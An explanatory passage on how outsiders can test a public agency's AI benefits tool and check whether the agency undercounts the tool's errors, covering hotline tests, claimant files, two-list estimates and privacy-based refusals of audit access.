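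Anyone can test whether a public reporting channel works. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor, tested the whistleblowing hotlines of 250 companies and found that a fifth had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, according to ProMarket. If the public can use the AI tool, outsiders can also test it on made-up cases with known answers. A union can survey its members without asking their employer. Outsiders can check old news stories and court rulings to see whether the agency ever disclosed a failure before someone else did. They can also compare the agency with others that use the same tool and publish more.

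Claimants' files can show how incomplete the official count is. If a benefits office says it recorded five AI errors last year and a legal advice center can document 40 from the same year, the office failed to record at least 35 of them. The files can't show the tool's overall error rate, because people with wrong decisions are more likely to seek help.

If outsiders make a two-list estimate from the advice center's files and tribunal rulings, it could be much too low. The center may have sent many of its clients to the tribunal, which would make the lists overlap heavily. Both lists would also leave out people who never realized their payment was wrong.

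An office may refuse an auditor access because privacy law forbids it to hand over claimants' files, so a refusal doesn't prove that the office is hiding failures. The auditor can instead ask for figures that identify nobody, such as how many cases the tool handled each month and how often caseworkers changed its answer, since the office has little reason to refuse those on privacy grounds.
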